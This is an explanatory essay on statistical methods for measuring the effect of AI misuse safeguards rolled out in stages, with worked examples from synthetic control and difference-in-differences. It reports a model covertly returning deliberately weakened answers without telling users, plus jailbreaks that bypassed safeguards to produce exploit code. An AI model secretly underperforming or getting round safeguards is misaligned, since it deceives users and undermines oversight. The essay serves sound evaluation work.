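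In a staggered rollout, it matters whether each region has to learn separately. Suppose a classifier prevents 60 cases in its first month, 45 in its second and 30 in its third, as people share ways to evade it. If those techniques work everywhere and spread freely, misusers in later waves know them from the first day:

| Start date | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 4 | −60 | −45 | −30 |
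| Month 5 | | −45 | −30 |
| Month 6 | | | −30 |

Averaging the effects by time since the start of exposure gives −45 for the first month, −37.5 for the second and −30 for the third. The classifier therefore seems to have lost a third of its effect, but the effects by calendar month show that it has lost half.

If learning were local, every wave would start at −60. Comparing the waves' first-month effects can therefore help distinguish shared from local learning, as long as nothing else changed between the months. For example, a new jailbreak unrelated to the classifier could produce the same pattern as shared learning. The company would also have to keep the classifier fixed during the comparison or record every update, because retraining can restore some of the lost effect.

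Shared learning is another form of interference, because what attackers learn when the safeguard is switched on in one region weakens it in the next. They can practise in the first region for weeks before the rollout reaches the others. A short rollout gives them less time to practise but gives the company less data on how the effect fades.

### Secret start dates and hidden safeguards

A company can limit anticipation by keeping the start dates secret until they arrive, as in the lottery run by an outside evaluator. But users, customers and regulators may reasonably expect to know what a product will refuse to do. A company can hardly keep a usage policy secret, because people can't follow a rule they haven't seen.

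A dispute in June 2026 showed how strongly people can object to hidden safeguards. Anthropic had released Fable 5 with limits on requests about developing cutting-edge AI. Users were notified when safeguards sent a cybersecurity or biology request to a weaker model. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that, for AI development requests, the model gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

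Researchers and developers protested within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage", and the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert called it anti-science. Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguards visible and refine them, warning that users might see more false positives in the meantime.

Hiding a safeguard would probably slow displacement and learning, because someone who doesn't know that it has weakened an answer has less reason to rephrase the request or switch to another provider. Anthropic said that enforcing the restriction in this way avoided helping the people most willing to break its terms. But harmless users would also get worse answers without knowing it. If 0.03% of requests were affected, a service with 10 million requests a week would weaken 3,000 answers, and a person who relied on one of them would have no reason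 to check it or appeal. The effect measured in the study would also hold only while the safeguard stayed secret.

The company can keep the rollout schedule secret without hiding the safeguard itself. It can publish what the classifier blocks, say that the classifier will reach all regions in random order within a stated period, and notify users whenever it blocks a request. The first notices will reveal that the safeguard has started in a region, but by then it will be too late for people to anticipate the start date.

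This still allows some anticipation, since people in waiting regions know the classifier will arrive soon. A shorter rollout period gives them less time to react. Business customers are harder to accommodate, because a hospital or a security firm may need notice before a classifier starts blocking its work. The company could tell them their dates in confidence and exclude their traffic from the main estimate, which would then not cover misuse through business accounts.

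## Estimating effects when the company chose the dates

If a safeguard's start date wasn't set by lottery, an analyst has to find out why it started then, and then make an assumption about how misuse would have changed without it. xAI, for example, restricted Grok's images because misuse had surged. Two other rollouts in 2026 had different causes, and only one of them left any deployment for comparison.

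### Two rollouts without a lottery

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found prompts that got past its safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model on 12 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

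The date therefore depended on a newly found bypass and on talks with the government. Several other things changed at the same time. Subscribers could use up to half of their weekly limit on Fable 5 until 7 July, and needed usage credits after that. Anthropic also began inviting security researchers to submit jailbreaks, which would add attacks by people who mean no harm.

Synthetic control can't estimate the new classifier's effect here, because no untreated deployment remained and the history before the suspension was only three days long. Every Fable 5 product that came back had the new classifier, and the outside cloud platforms still waiting had no Fable 5. Only approved organisations could use Mythos 5. Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout, but it received the requests that Fable 5 blocked, so its misuse rate also depended on the classifier.

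The rollout of ChatGPT's age prediction is more useful to an analyst. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced the rollout for consumer plans on 20 January. The system estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as stated age, account age and the times of day the user is active. If it estimates that they are, ChatGPT restricts content such as graphic violence and sexual role play. OpenAI described the launch as part of its work on teen safety. Panzer (2026), in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, reported that the company had faced seven lawsuits over psychological harm in 2025. The EU rollout was to follow "in the coming weeks", delayed by regional requirements.

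For those weeks, EU countries had no age prediction, so an analyst could compare a country such as Canada with a weighted average of them. But because of the law, all the donors were in one region, so anything that affected the whole EU at once would look like an effect of the safeguard. OpenAI also planned to keep improving the system during the rollout. Counting harmful content that reaches minors would also be difficult, because it requires knowing which accounts belong to minors, which the new system itself estimates.

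Governments can also affect when a whole model is released. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI had been asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

### Shared shocks and sensitivities

If some untreated deployments remain, synthetic control can work without a lottery when misuse follows a factor model:

$$Y_{jt}(0)=\delta_t+\lambda_t'\mu_j+\varepsilon_{jt}$$

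$\delta_t$ is a shock that affects every deployment equally. The vector $\lambda_t$ contains other shared shocks in week $t$, such as how widely a jailbreak has spread, and $\mu_j$ contains deployment $j$'s sensitivities to them. The last term is noise specific to one deployment in one week. Abadie points out that difference-in-differences is the special case in which $\lambda_t$ never changes, so deployments differ only by constant gaps.

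If a single shared shock adds 2 cases per unit in deployment A, 1 in B and 3 in C, then half of B plus half of C responds to it exactly as A does. Weights that matched A as the shock rose and fell before the safeguard started will also match A's response to the shock afterwards.

With two shared shocks, one week of data may not be enough. In this invented example, free trials bring in spammers, and B and C have very different weaknesses:

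| Deployment | Sensitivity to jailbreaks | Sensitivity to free trials | Week 1 (shocks 5 and 5) | Week 2 (shocks 6 and 2) | Rollout week (shocks 10 and 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, without the safeguard | 2 | 2 | 20 | 16 | 22 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 20 | 24 | 40 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| Half B, half C | 2 | 2 | 20 | 16 | 22 |

In week 1, all three deployments have the same rate, so any weights fit. An analyst who had only that week might put all the weight on B, and a useless safeguard would then appear to prevent 18 cases per 100,000 in the rollout week. Week 2 rules this out, because the two shocks differ in that week and only equal weights still match A.

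Real misuse rates also contain noise. Weights that give the wrong sensitivities can match the past only if the noise happens to offset the error every week. This could easily happen over two weeks but is very unlikely over a hundred.

### The bias bound

Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller turned this reasoning into a bound in their 2010 study of California's tobacco law. It applies when the synthetic control matches the treated unit's past exactly and the noise is independent from week to week. In its simplest form, it is

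$$|\text{bias}|\ \le\ \frac{\bar\lambda^2F}{\xi}\,\sqrt J\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T_0}},$$

where $F$ is the number of shared shocks, $\bar\lambda$ the largest size that any of them reaches, $J$ the number of donors, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise, and $T_0$ the number of weeks before the start date. The remaining term, $\xi$, measures how much the shocks varied in the past, taking the combination of shocks that varied least.

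For example, suppose there are ten donors, noise of 2 cases per 100,000, and one shared shock that never exceeds 1 in size and has an average square of 0.5. The bound is then 3.7 cases per 100,000 after 12 weeks and 1.8 after 52.

The bound is small when the rates have little noise, the history is long and there are few shared shocks. Adding donors raises it because there are then more ways to fit noise. Abadie therefore advises dropping donors that differ a lot from the treated unit. Matching on recorded traits, such as language or the share of free accounts, also helps because it leaves fewer hidden sensitivities to match.

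A longer history isn't always better. If a model upgrade six months ago changed which deployments attract misuse, weights fitted to older data will partly reflect sensitivities that no longer apply. Abadie suggests giving recent data more weight in such cases.

### Four ways the match can fail

The first danger is having too little data from before the rollout. With ten donors and three weeks of data, some blend will probably fit almost perfectly, even if its sensitivities are quite wrong. A close fit over a few weeks is therefore weak evidence that the blend is a good comparison, especially if misuse rates are erratic.

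Noise causes trouble even with a very long history. *Synthetic Parallel Trends* (2025) distinguishes weights that match the recorded outcomes, noise included, from weights that match only the part due to shared shocks. Ferman and Pinto (2019), in *Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Pre-Treatment Fit*, prove that when the recorded outcomes can't be matched exactly and the number of donors is fixed, the weights generally don't settle on the right sensitivities. As the history grows, they come to minimise

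$$\big(\text{gap in average level}\big)^2+\Delta'\Omega\,\Delta+\sigma^2\Big(1+\sum_j w_j^2\Big),\qquad \Delta=\mu_1-\sum_j w_j\mu_j,$$

where $\Omega$ describes how much the shared shocks varied in the past. The last term is smallest when the weights are equal, because averaging several donors cancels some of their noise. Least squares therefore moves some weight away from the best match.

Suppose A and B each have a sensitivity of 1 to one shared shock, C has a sensitivity of 0, and all three have the same average level. The right synthetic control for A would put all the weight on B. But if the noise has the same variance as the shock, the method puts two thirds of the weight on B and one third on C. When a later shock adds 12 cases in A and B, the synthetic control rises by only 8, so a safeguard in A that has no effect seems to add 4 cases. If the noise has a tenth of the shock's variance,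 B gets 92% of the weight and the error falls to 1 case.

These errors become a bias when the start date is related to the shocks. If shocks in the rollout week are on average like past shocks, the errors average out in a version of the estimator with an intercept. But a company that launches a classifier because a jailbreak is spreading everywhere has picked a week with a large shock.

Ferman and Pinto recommend subtracting each unit's past average before fitting the weights, which has the same effect as adding an intercept. With a long history and shocks that behave the same way before and after the start date, the resulting estimate has a mean squared error no larger than that of difference-in-differences. They also recommend comparing the two estimates, because a large difference suggests that the date was related to the shocks and that both estimates are biased.

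In other cases no blend has the right sensitivities, because the treated deployment is more extreme than every donor. *On the Misspecification of Linear Assumptions in Synthetic Controls* bounds the error when no linear combination of donors equals the treated unit, and finds that the error is small when the mismatch is small. But the mismatch may be large when a company launches in its riskiest market.

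The last failure is the hardest to see in advance, because a new shock can affect deployments differently even if they matched in the past. Suppose B and C both matched A perfectly for a year, and then someone publishes a jailbreak that works only through voice mode. Voice makes up 30% of requests in A and B but none in C. If the jailbreak adds 40 cases per 100,000 voice requests, misuse rises by 12 per 100,000 requests in A and B and stays the same in C. If the synthetic control is C alone, the estimated effect of the safeguard will include all 12. If it weights B and C equally, the estimate will include 6.

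Spruk (2026), in *Synthetic Control under Out-of-Span Common Shocks*, calls such a shock a silent factor and gives the example of the 2012 sanctions on Iran. Oil prices collapsed two years later, and Iran depended on oil more than any country in the natural donor pool. The synthetic Iran closely matched Iran's past income, with a typical error of 0.014 in log income per person, but its oil revenue as a share of GDP was 15.5 percentage points lower than Iran's. The standard synthetic control estimate of the loss from sanctions was 12% in 2012–15 and 8% after that. The 12% loss remained after every adjustment for oil, but the later loss disappeared after any of them. Spruk concludes that the long-run effect can't be identified with these donors.

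Spruk also derives a bound that doesn't require a perfect match:

$$|\text{bias}_t|\le \kappa_t\,\eta$$

Here $\eta$ is the part of the past misfit that comes from wrong sensitivities, and the leverage $\kappa_t$ measures how much the shocks in period $t$ differ from past shocks. The average of $\kappa_t^2$ over the pre-treatment periods equals the number of factors. In the Iran study, $\kappa_t$ reached 31 by 2024. If all of the past misfit came from wrong sensitivities, the bias in that year could be as large as 0.43 in log income, several times the estimated effect.

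Analysts can address this by measuring exposure to the shock directly. In the voice-mode example, an analyst who also matches the share of voice requests will put all the weight on B. If A used voice mode more than any donor did, no weighted average of the donors could match it. Spruk's method then uses the donors to estimate how misuse changed with exposure, and corrects for the remaining gap. This correction assumes that misuse changes roughly linearly with exposure, and the company must know which feature the jailbreak exploits.

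### A safeguard triggered by a spike

Companies introduce many safeguards because misuse has jumped in one place. Suppose every deployment has 10 cases of misuse per 100,000 requests each week, until one jumps to 16 for reasons specific to that deployment. The company switches on a safeguard there, but it has no effect. Half of the jump lasts into the next week, so the rate falls to 13, as it would have without the safeguard.

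| Method | Calculation | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Before-after comparison with the spike week | 13 − 16 | −3 |
| Difference-in-differences from the spike week | (13 − 16) − (10 − 10) | −3 |
| Synthetic control | 13 − 10 | +3 |

The before-after comparison gives −3 because it treats the whole jump as permanent. Synthetic control gives +3 because all the donors are at 10, so no weighted average of them can reproduce what remains of the jump. More data from before the jump wouldn't help.

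If a share $\rho$ of the jump persists, the before-after error is $-6(1-\rho)$ and the synthetic control error is $+6\rho$. The true effect therefore lies between the two estimates for any $\rho$ from 0 to 1, if nothing else changed. If a working safeguard had cut the rate from 13 to 7, the estimates would have been −9 and −3, on either side of the true effect of −6. The company could honestly report that range. It could narrow the range by checking how quickly earlier spikes faded without a safeguard, leaving out any that staff had dealt with by hand.

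Labour economists call the mirror image of this problem Ashenfelter's dip. Zhang (2026), in *Causal Inference under Dynamic Selection and Latent Heterogeneity*, explains that workers' earnings often fall shortly before they join a training programme and would partly recover without it, so difference-in-differences makes the training look too effective. *Selection and parallel trends* (2022) describes a version in which people join once their earnings drop below a fixed threshold. A safeguard that starts when misuse rises above a threshold follows the same rule in reverse. According to *Parallel Trends and Dynamic Choices* (2022), parallel trends are likely to fail whenever decisions depend on past outcomes.

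Temporary highs in the donors' misuse rates can also bias the estimate. If the treated region always has high misuse, the donors that match it best may be ordinary regions having an unusually bad month. Their rates soon fall back while the treated region's rate stays high, so a safeguard that has no effect appears to have increased misuse.

Illenberger, Small and Shaw (2019), in *Regression to the Mean's Impact on the Synthetic Control Method*, simulated data with one treated unit, 40 controls and no treatment effect. Their placebo test should give false positives 5% of the time. With synthetic control, the rate reached 40% when the treated unit's mean was far above the controls' and successive measurements were independent. It was 18% when successive measurements had a correlation of 0.9, because high values then regressed toward the mean more slowly. With difference-in-differences without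 matching, the rate stayed at about 5%.

The correction estimates how far each unit should drift back towards its own mean and subtracts the result. It restored the 5% rate when the noise followed a bell curve, but the rate rose to as much as 12% when extreme values were more common. Misuse data with occasional large spikes probably resemble the second case.

### Which reasons for a start date cause bias

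Ferman and Pinto's setting allows the choice of deployment and date to depend on shared shocks and on deployments' sensitivities to them, but not on a deployment's own noise. For example, a company might start with its English-language products because a jailbreak is spreading in English. Synthetic control can still work in that case if the weights match the products' sensitivities. The setting does not cover a company that reacts to a spike in one product alone.

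In *Large-Sample Properties of the Synthetic Control Method under Selection on Unobservables*, Arkhangelsky and Hirshberg allow treatment to depend on both permanent hidden traits and recorded past outcomes, including a recent spike. They require a history long enough to reveal the hidden traits, and units like the treated ones must have had a real chance of staying untreated. If several other deployments had also jumped to 16 but received no safeguard, synthetic control could have put its weight on them. They would also have fallen to 13, so the estimate would have been zero. Under a rule that protects every deployment above 15, no such donors exist.

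The simulation mentioned earlier in which difference-in-differences was severely biased had 400 units and eight periods of history. Adoption depended on hidden traits and on shocks in the last two periods before treatment. The 95% intervals from synthetic control contained the true effect 93–95% of the time, compared with at most 19% for a standard regression version of difference-in-differences. A company with a dozen regions can't expect the same performance, although one that varies a safeguard across hundreds of business customers might.

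This result fails if a hidden shock occurs just before the start date. If a new product feature changed each deployment's sensitivity in the final week before the start, only that week's data contain information about the change, however long the record is. Arkhangelsky and Hirshberg show that a second variable can help if it reflects the same sensitivity throughout the history. For a misuse classifier, this variable might be another kind of misuse that always depended on the feature's likely users.

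Estimates can also be biased when the company has private information about the future. Suppose an informant tells the safety team that a fraud ring will move into Brazil next month, so the team launches a classifier there first. Misuse then rises even though the classifier helps, which makes the classifier look less effective than it is. Methods that rely on past misuse rates can't remove this bias, because those rates don't reflect the reason for the launch.

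Imbens and Viviano (2023), in *Identification and Inference for Synthetic Controls with Confounding*, separate who gets treated from when. Synthetic control can allow the date to depend on shared shocks in any way, provided the weights match the treated unit on the few hidden traits that influenced who was treated. Forecasting the treated unit from its own past can allow for any permanent differences between units, but that past has to contain the shocks that influenced the date. When a company introduces a safeguard in its riskiest region during a worldwide surge in misuse, both the choice of region and the choice of date are confounded.

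Rollouts on several dates are harder to analyse. Zhang notes that Arkhangelsky and Hirshberg's result for a single treatment date doesn't directly extend to them. Zhang's method covers staggered rollouts by matching each treated unit with untreated units that had a similar long history and similar recent outcomes. Zhang applied the method to US family planning programmes, which counties with higher recent fertility were more likely to get, and estimated larger falls in fertility than difference-in-differences did. The method needs many units and a long panel.

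The number of available donors also falls as a staggered rollout continues. Eslami (2026), in *Risk-Set Transported Synthetic Control with Difference-in-Differences Adjustment under Staggered Treatment Adoption*, warns that the estimated effect can jump when a heavily weighted donor gets the treatment and the analyst refits the weights. If the company protects its riskiest regions first, the remaining donors resemble those regions less and less. Eslami proposes passing a departing donor's weight mostly to similar donors, and a small set of simulations suggests that doing this in moderation reduces the error.

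### Methods that need only one of two assumptions

Analysts can protect themselves against one wrong assumption by combining methods. Sun, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Meets Synthetic Control*, propose an estimator that works if either parallel trends or the synthetic control condition holds. Leaving aside background traits, it is

$$\hat\tau=(Y_{1t}-Y_{1,t-1})-\sum_j w_j\,(Y_{jt}-Y_{j,t-1}),$$

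where week $t-1$ is the last one before the safeguard, and the weights sum to one and match the treated group's past averages.

Under parallel trends, every donor's rate changes by as much as the treated deployment's would have without treatment, so any weights that sum to one give the correct effect. Under the synthetic control condition, the weighted average of the donors' rates equals the treated deployment's untreated rate in both weeks, so the estimate is also correct. In the first example with deployments A to D, the weights were half on B and half on C. Between weeks 3 and 4, A's rate fell by 6 and the weighted average of B and C rose by 12, giving the true effect of −18 even though parallel trends didn't hold.

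The method requires many people in each group and at least as many periods as control groups. AI companies easily meet the first condition, since each deployment may have millions of accounts. But averaging over many accounts removes only individual differences, not the effect of a jailbreak that affects one whole deployment.

Synthetic difference-in-differences, a method from 2021, offers similar protection by weighting past weeks as well as donors. Imbens and Viviano show that its bias is a product of two gaps. With one shared shock, and ignoring noise, it is

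$$\text{bias}=\Big(\lambda_t-\sum_{s\le T_0} v_s\lambda_s\Big)\Big(\mu_1-\sum_j w_j\mu_j\Big),$$

where $v_s$ is the weight on past week $s$. The bias is zero if the weighted past weeks have the same shock as the rollout week, or if the weighted donors have the same sensitivity as the treated deployment. Partial success on both also helps. If the shock is 30 in the rollout week and 25 in the weighted past, and the sensitivities differ by 0.2, the bias is 5 × 0.2 = 1. Synthetic control without the past weeks would have a bias of 30 × 0.2 = 6.

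Neither method solves the spike problem. Sun and colleagues' formula needs at least one of two assumptions to hold, but both fail in this case, and it gives −3 for the useless safeguard. Synthetic difference-in-differences could give anything from −3 to +3, depending on how much weight it gives the spike week.

### Checks on the estimate

Backdating can reveal anticipation, and it can also test whether a synthetic control predicts well, since a good one should keep tracking the treated unit between the false start date and the real one. Abadie backdated German reunification from 1990 to 1980. The synthetic West Germany still tracked the real one through the 1980s, and a gap opened only around 1990.

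In the spike example, backdating shows a gap of 6 in the week before the safeguard started. The analyst can see from this that something else happened first, but not how much of the jump would have lasted. Backdating also can't detect a voice-mode jailbreak that appears only after the real start date.

Leaving out one donor at a time shows whether the result depends on a single deployment. In the reunification study, the estimated effect stayed negative whichever country Abadie left out. If dropping one region changes a safeguard's estimated effect a lot while the fit before the rollout stays the same, the analyst should look for a local shock or another safeguard in that region.

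Sensitivity analysis measures how wrong the assumptions would have to be to change the conclusion. Spruk bounds the bias by $M$ times the leverage times the past misfit, where $M$ is the share of the misfit that comes from wrong sensitivities. Suppose a classifier seems to prevent 12 cases per 100,000, the typical past misfit is 1.5 and the leverage is 10. Ignoring noise, the bias could explain the whole effect if $M$ were at least 0.8 (12/15), which is called the breakdown value. For Iran's losses in 2012–15, the breakdown value was only 0.21 to 0.41 once Spruk allowed for noise. Spruk warns that $M$ can exceed 1 when the weights have overfitted the past, so even a breakdown value of 0.8 doesn't prove an effect.

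### Adding chance to a chosen date

A company that wants to respond to misuse can still leave part of the timing to chance. When a deployment's misuse rate crosses a threshold, the company could toss a coin to decide whether the safeguard starts at once or two weeks later. Suppose two deployments jump to 16 and only one gets the useless safeguard. Both fall to 13, so the comparison correctly gives an effect of zero. Over many spikes, the analyst would compare deployments that had the same recent misuse and differed only in the toss. Because some safeguards would be delayed, this method would suit only minor misuse, such as spam.

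The table lists the assumptions an analyst must make under each kind of timing. All four kinds also require consistent measurement of misuse, no displacement between deployments and no anticipation. For a random date in one deployment, Chen's bound holds without a model of misuse, but it guarantees only results close to those of the best fixed weighted average of donors.

| How the company set the dates | Assumptions about the timing | Assumptions about misuse without the safeguard |
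|---|---|---|
| Random dates across deployments | The analyst knows each deployment's chances, and the company keeps to the draw | None for unbiasedness, if the analyst uses MUSC with weights fixed before the draw |
| A random date for one deployment | The analyst knows the chance of each week, and the company keeps to the draw | Averages and co-movements stay stable over a long history, and some blend of donors tracks the deployment apart from a constant gap |
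| Dates random given known traits | The analyst has recorded every trait that affected the timing, knows the chances or estimates them correctly, and has comparable deployments that could have started at other times | None for unbiasedness if the chances are known and the weights take them into account |
| Dates chosen in response to misuse | The choice depended only on shared shocks, permanent traits and recorded past misuse, and similar deployments remained untreated | A factor model holds with stable sensitivities, a long history and little noise; some blend of donors matches the deployment, including any recent spike; and no new shock affects them differently |
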